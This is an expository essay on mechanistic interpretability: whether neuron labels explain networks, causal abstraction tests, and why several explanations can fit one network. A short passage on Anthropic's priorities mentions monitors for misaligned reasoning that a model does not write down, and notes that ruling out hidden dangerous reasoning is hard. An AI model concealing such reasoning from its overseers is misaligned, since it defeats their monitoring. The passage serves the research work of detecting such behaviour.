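*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three researchers' reactions. Chris Potts, who has defended interpretability research in general, considered Cammarata's essay hardly more than a hunch and said that it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the state of the field. Nanda also thinks that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

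Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now, because the studies published in November tested descriptions of neurons by experiment. Those studies did not address his other point, about the underlying problems.

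*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) later tested whether Goodfire's results apply to other models. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each one needs per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%, as in Goodfire's experiment.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up.

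| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also suggests that the model Goodfire tested is less sparse than the 92.2% figure implies. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. If that group is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. It needs about 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

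Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining one token in the largest Gemma 3 model could require listing 286,000 labels. This supports the doubt that a network has a short explanation, at least if the explanation is a list of neurons. Explaining a single task may require far fewer labels, as the verb experiments showed, because most of the listed neurons contribute to other aspects of the prediction.

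The neuron findings may also not apply to every network design. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, neurons explained the activations less completely than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. People also found neuron-based explanations harder to interpret. Cammarata would expect an older network to have fewer readable neurons. He says that when his team updated InceptionV1's design without changing its size or training data, the share of readable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

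### Where superposition may remain

A network could have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained language model but not in its neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the residual stream has a greater need for compression. In microgpt, 64 neurons add to a residual stream of only 16 numbers, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

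Overlap in the residual stream makes connections hard to read even when people know what the parts mean. In the example with three features, suppose one layer writes feature 2 into the two activations and a later layer reads feature 1. The connection between them has a strength of −0.5 only because the features' directions overlap, and the features themselves may be unrelated. Someone who read the connections as a program might conclude that feature 2 is there to suppress feature 1.

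Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, define interference weights as connections that do nothing useful or make the model worse. They trained a one-layer language model and broke it down into connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. To tell useful connections from interference, they measured how much each one affects the model's output and whether it helps. Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between pairs of features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Removing interference could leave a simpler network that people can read, but researchers first have to identify the interference accurately.

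### Labels and the algorithm that combines them

Cammarata's 90% is an estimate of the share of neuron poles with one main function, while Hilton's 0.01% is a judgment about how much of the whole computation people understand, which there is no agreed way to measure. Both figures could be roughly right, because people can know what the parts of a network respond to without knowing the algorithm that combines them.

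In one of the three-unit networks for exclusive-or, one neuron detects "at least one input is 1", another detects "both inputs are 1", and the output subtracts the second from the first. If the output added them instead, the network would count the inputs that are 1. Both neurons would keep the same labels, and only the weights would differ. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each need 2,000 labels, but there are a million possible connections between them. Jonas and Kording had a similar problem with the 6502 chip, where they could match patterns of activity to known signals without discovering how the chip adds.

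To show that they know the algorithm, researchers would have to describe what the labeled parts do together and use that description to predict outputs before running the network. The inputs should differ from those they used to find the labels. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests random words, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The explanation should also predict the model's behavior better than a person could from the prompt alone. Otherwise, "the model will talk about Colorado" could count as a success whenever the prompt asks about Colorado.

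Another test is to replace the parts with the proposed procedure. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons at once in the network that adds on a clock face, and its accuracy stayed the same. Goodfire's 73% result comes from simulating single neurons. Simulating every neuron in a circuit together would be much harder, because errors in one layer change the inputs to the next. Researchers should also change several neurons together and predict the combined effect, since a neuron's contribution can depend on the others' activity.

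For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, as Google DeepMind's did earlier. The Anthropic team now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. A monitor for one kind of reasoning can work with a few reliable labels, but showing that the model contains no other dangerous reasoning would require knowing much more of the model's algorithm.

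## Whether there is one correct higher-level explanation

Two researchers could study the same network and describe different algorithms that pass the same tests, although people who talk about "the learned algorithm" usually assume that a network has only one. How often researchers can reach different explanations depends on how strict the tests are. Some of the strictest tests come from a theory called causal abstraction.

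### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

A proposed algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. To compare the two, researchers need a mapping that specifies which activations stand for each variable.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the idea with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

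If each object is a 0 or a 1, a simplified version of their network can do the task like this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

output = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂).

An output of 0 means "alike" and 1 means "not alike". Under the mapping, the first pair matches when h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and the second pair matches when h₃ and h₄ are both 0.

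To test the algorithm, a researcher runs it on one input but sets the variable for the first pair to its value on a second input. The researcher then makes the same change in the network by copying h₁ and h₂ from its run on the second input into its run on the first.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Algorithm's answer | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 0, 1, 1 | differs | matches | not alike | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
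| Input 0, 0, 1, 0 | matches | differs | not alike | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| First input, with the first pair's value from the second | matches | matches | alike | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

After the swap, the algorithm and the network both answer "alike", which neither did for the original inputs. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the algorithm and the network agree, which in this example is every time.

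The test can reject an algorithm that gets every answer right. Comparing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, and then comparing those results, gives the correct answer for all 16 inputs. But the network can't be working this way, because its hidden activations are all 0 for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, although the first and third objects match only in the first case.

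In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely match separate groups of neurons. In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on a version of this task and found no such match, but they could locate the variables after rotating the activations, which means reading them in a different basis. Researchers now usually train the mapping to make the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible. The mapping is essential because agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

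### Thousands of explanations for exclusive-or

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data single out one set of parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

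The researchers first looked for circuits that still computed exclusive-or perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, about 536 sets of labels fitted a circuit's activations, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

A neuron can have more than one label because someone has to decide which activations count as "off" and which as "on". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If both 1 and 2 count as "on", the neuron detects that at least one input is 1. If only 2 counts as "on", it detects that both inputs are 1. The labels of later neurons have to be consistent with this choice, which rules out some combinations of labels but often leaves many.

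Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from algorithms. They counted 56 ways to build exclusive-or from simple gates in a network of this depth, and tested two of them on the network by swapping variables. Both passed perfectly, with 159 different mappings onto the network in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labeled circuit.

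Some of this is probably because the networks were larger than the task required. A network with spare neurons may contain several working copies of the same circuit, in which case a list of several circuits is accurate. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on more tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. A language model has to fit many tasks into its neurons, so it might allow fewer explanations of each.

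A language model has too many circuits for anyone to check this by trying them all. But the problem does occur in networks with more than a handful of neurons. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers alone.

### What happens when any mapping is allowed

In these experiments, researchers still limited the kinds of mapping they considered. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task passes the swapping test on any network that solves it, given a few assumptions:

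- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs
- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the proof works because if every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input. A complicated enough mapping can then calculate from them the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, it can set the activations so that the network gives whatever answer the algorithm requires. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to store the input and output the required answer.

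The small network for comparing pairs is an exception because it discards information. After its first layer, it can't distinguish 0, 0, 0, 0 from 0, 0, 1, 1. Language models seem to discard very little.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether researchers could find such mappings in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a complex mapping, the algorithm and the models agreed in 100% of tests. This happened even when the models had random parameters and could not do the task, so the ability to do it must have come from the mapping.

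The mapping did badly, however, on test sentences with names that were not in its training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that someone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that the learned version will work on new ones.

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only simple mappings, such as rotations, they may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way, but if they allow every mapping, passing the test means nothing. In the experiments with Pythia, the results for simple mappings followed the model's real ability more closely as training progressed. This suggests that simple mappings are better evidence, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that conclusion formally.

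### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers argued about a similar problem long before researchers trained mappings for language models. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes two versions of it. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every program of a simple kind that has no inputs or outputs. John Searle argued that for any program and any sufficiently complex object, there is some description under which the object is running the program.

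Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. The atoms in a rock never stop moving, so the rock's exact physical state changes from one second to the next. Someone could label its state A in the first second, B in the next, then A again, and so on. Under these labels the rock has run the program, and under other labels it has run a different one.

The standard reply is that such a mapping is too permissive because its labels cover only what the rock happened to do. A computer running the program would also have behaved correctly if its state had been different. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a physical system runs a program only if the system divides into parts that affect one another the same way the program's parts do.

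Causal abstraction already requires the right causes and effects, because it compares the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider the theorem by Sutter and colleagues a stronger version of the old argument. The causal requirement is not enough to rule out absurd mappings, so researchers need a further restriction.

Geiger and colleagues add that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding such mappings in practice, but on the task of comparing pairs, this was true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried. With complex mappings, the other two fitted the trained network almost perfectly.

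### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can also disagree about whether two networks use the same algorithm. The best-known case concerns modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They concluded that networks with ordinary attention used the angle-adding method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and named it the clock. When they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, the networks seemed to use a different method, which they named the pizza.

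The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The point halfway between them is at 210°, half as far from the center as the numbers are. For 1 + 1, the halfway point is the 1 itself, at 30°. Both sums equal 2 modulo 12, and both halfway points are on the same line through the center, as are those of every other pair that adds up to 2 modulo 12. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest to the halfway point. The algorithm is called the pizza because the areas closest to each line look like slices.

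This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway points for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the center, although the answers are 8 and 10. A network can make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

The weakness can also be used to tell the methods apart. The pizza method should give the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, whereas distance should not affect the clock method's scores. Zhong and colleagues found these lower scores in the network with fixed attention but not in the one with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, a formula for the pizza method explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with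 about 75% for a clock formula.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number in that range is in both lists.

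Because 59 is prime, no smaller divisors produce neat lists like these. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and the groups from several circles overlap at the right answer. The clock and the pizza would then be two ways of narrowing the answer, much as programmers can write the same search method with different ways of storing its list of places to visit.

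Any two methods look the same if the description is vague enough. "It adds numbers" covers the clock, the pizza and a table of memorized sums. The description by McCracken and colleagues is more informative because it makes predictions. For example, it implies that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus would roughly double the number of circles. The researchers found this kind of growth in networks of both types.

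In December 2025, some of the same researchers went further and argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the clock does not occur in practice. They examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the supposed clock contained the same disc of halfway points as the pizza. Its activations also depended on the distance between the two numbers, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable in this respect.

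The dispute is therefore partly about facts, not just about which level to choose. It also affects the best example of a recovered algorithm, because it concerns the steps that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated. Researchers have not clearly settled it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a later paper on modular multiplication, describes the work by Zhong and colleagues as evidence that the task has several algorithmic solutions, and also cites the proposal to unify them.

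Even if both methods exist, whether averaging points and adding angles count as one algorithm depends on what we want to know. The difference matters for predicting which sums a network with a single circle will get wrong, but not for estimating how many circles a network needs for a larger modulus.

### Ways to choose between explanations

Researchers could prefer the simplest explanation. This would rule out mappings as complicated as the ones for untrained language models, but it often leaves more than one candidate. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by simplicity, and they doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to dismiss a completely different explanation.

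Restricting the mappings helps more, but even simple mappings can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron added to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but nothing in the model uses it. Another direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

Suppose the extra neuron is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the model writes "is" when the activation along the other direction is negative and "are" when it is positive. Take one sentence about a man and one about a woman, where that activation is −0.5 in both. A mapping may use the value along the diagonal between the two directions. Replacing the diagonal value in the man's sentence with the one from the woman's raises both activations by 1, so the −0.5 becomes 0.5 and the model writes "are". A researcher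 could conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb, although it never does.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in real language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using only linear mappings, which are slightly more flexible than rotations. A good explanation must therefore match the network under interventions, but a match does not guarantee that the explanation is good, even with the kind of mapping most researchers consider safe.

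Geiger and colleagues put more weight on prediction. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some mapping passes the test, but they don't think every such mapping explains the network. An explanation should help people predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training. They cite a study in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. The mappings that failed on unfamiliar names would not meet this standard. Two explanations that make the same predictions would both meet it, but choosing the wrong one may do little harm.

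Researchers could also accept several explanations for different purposes. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Accepting several explanations works less well for someone who wants to know whether a network contains a dangerous procedure, because one acceptable explanation might include it and another might not.

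Researchers can sometimes compare two networks without describing either one's algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the behavior in question. If the two networks use the same algorithm, their activations should be no easier to tell apart than those of a network and its own variants.

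Sun and Toneva measured how similar the algorithms are in 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of the networks sort the list and others look for duplicates. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the average similarity was 0.43 among networks that sort and 0.01 between the two groups. Sharing an algorithm may therefore be a matter of degree. To use the method on ordinary language models, however, someone must first find the circuit for the task, and Méloux and colleagues showed that a network can have many circuits for the same task.

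In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues call for rules about what each kind of evidence allows researchers to conclude. For example, showing that a part of a network matters does not show what the part does. They also recommend treating the level of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers would start with neurons, circuits or larger patterns, test what stays the same across different networks and conditions, and switch to another level if it proves more stable.

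Hu and colleagues use a study of mice preparing to move to illustrate the value of combining interventions. Both halves of a mouse's brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. The first result alone is consistent with each half working independently, but together the results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Hu and colleagues do not test their rules on a network, and the rules do not guarantee that only one explanation will survive. Still, the rules give researchers with rival explanations a reason to look for an experiment that would distinguish between them.

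### Which views gain and lose

This evidence is most awkward for people who say that the arithmetic leaves out *the* learned algorithm. They can still say that the arithmetic leaves out useful facts about how a network works, and that tests can reject many proposed algorithms. But a claim to have found an algorithm is incomplete unless it states the level of description and the kinds of mapping the researchers allowed.

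The low-level description of a network is the same for everyone, while higher-level explanations depend partly on researchers' choices. This gives some support to people who say that networks are already understood, but it does not make the low-level description sufficient. It also weakens Guest and colleagues' claim that networks contain only data. If several higher-level descriptions fit a network, "it only stores associations" may be just one of them, and it needs the same kind of testing as the others.

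The effect on the third view is mixed. Small networks can have too many short explanations rather than none. But an explanation includes its mapping, which may be much longer than the algorithm. The algorithm for the mango sentence has one variable, yet matching it to an untrained model required a second neural network. Whether an explanation is short therefore depends on the combined length of the algorithm and the mapping.
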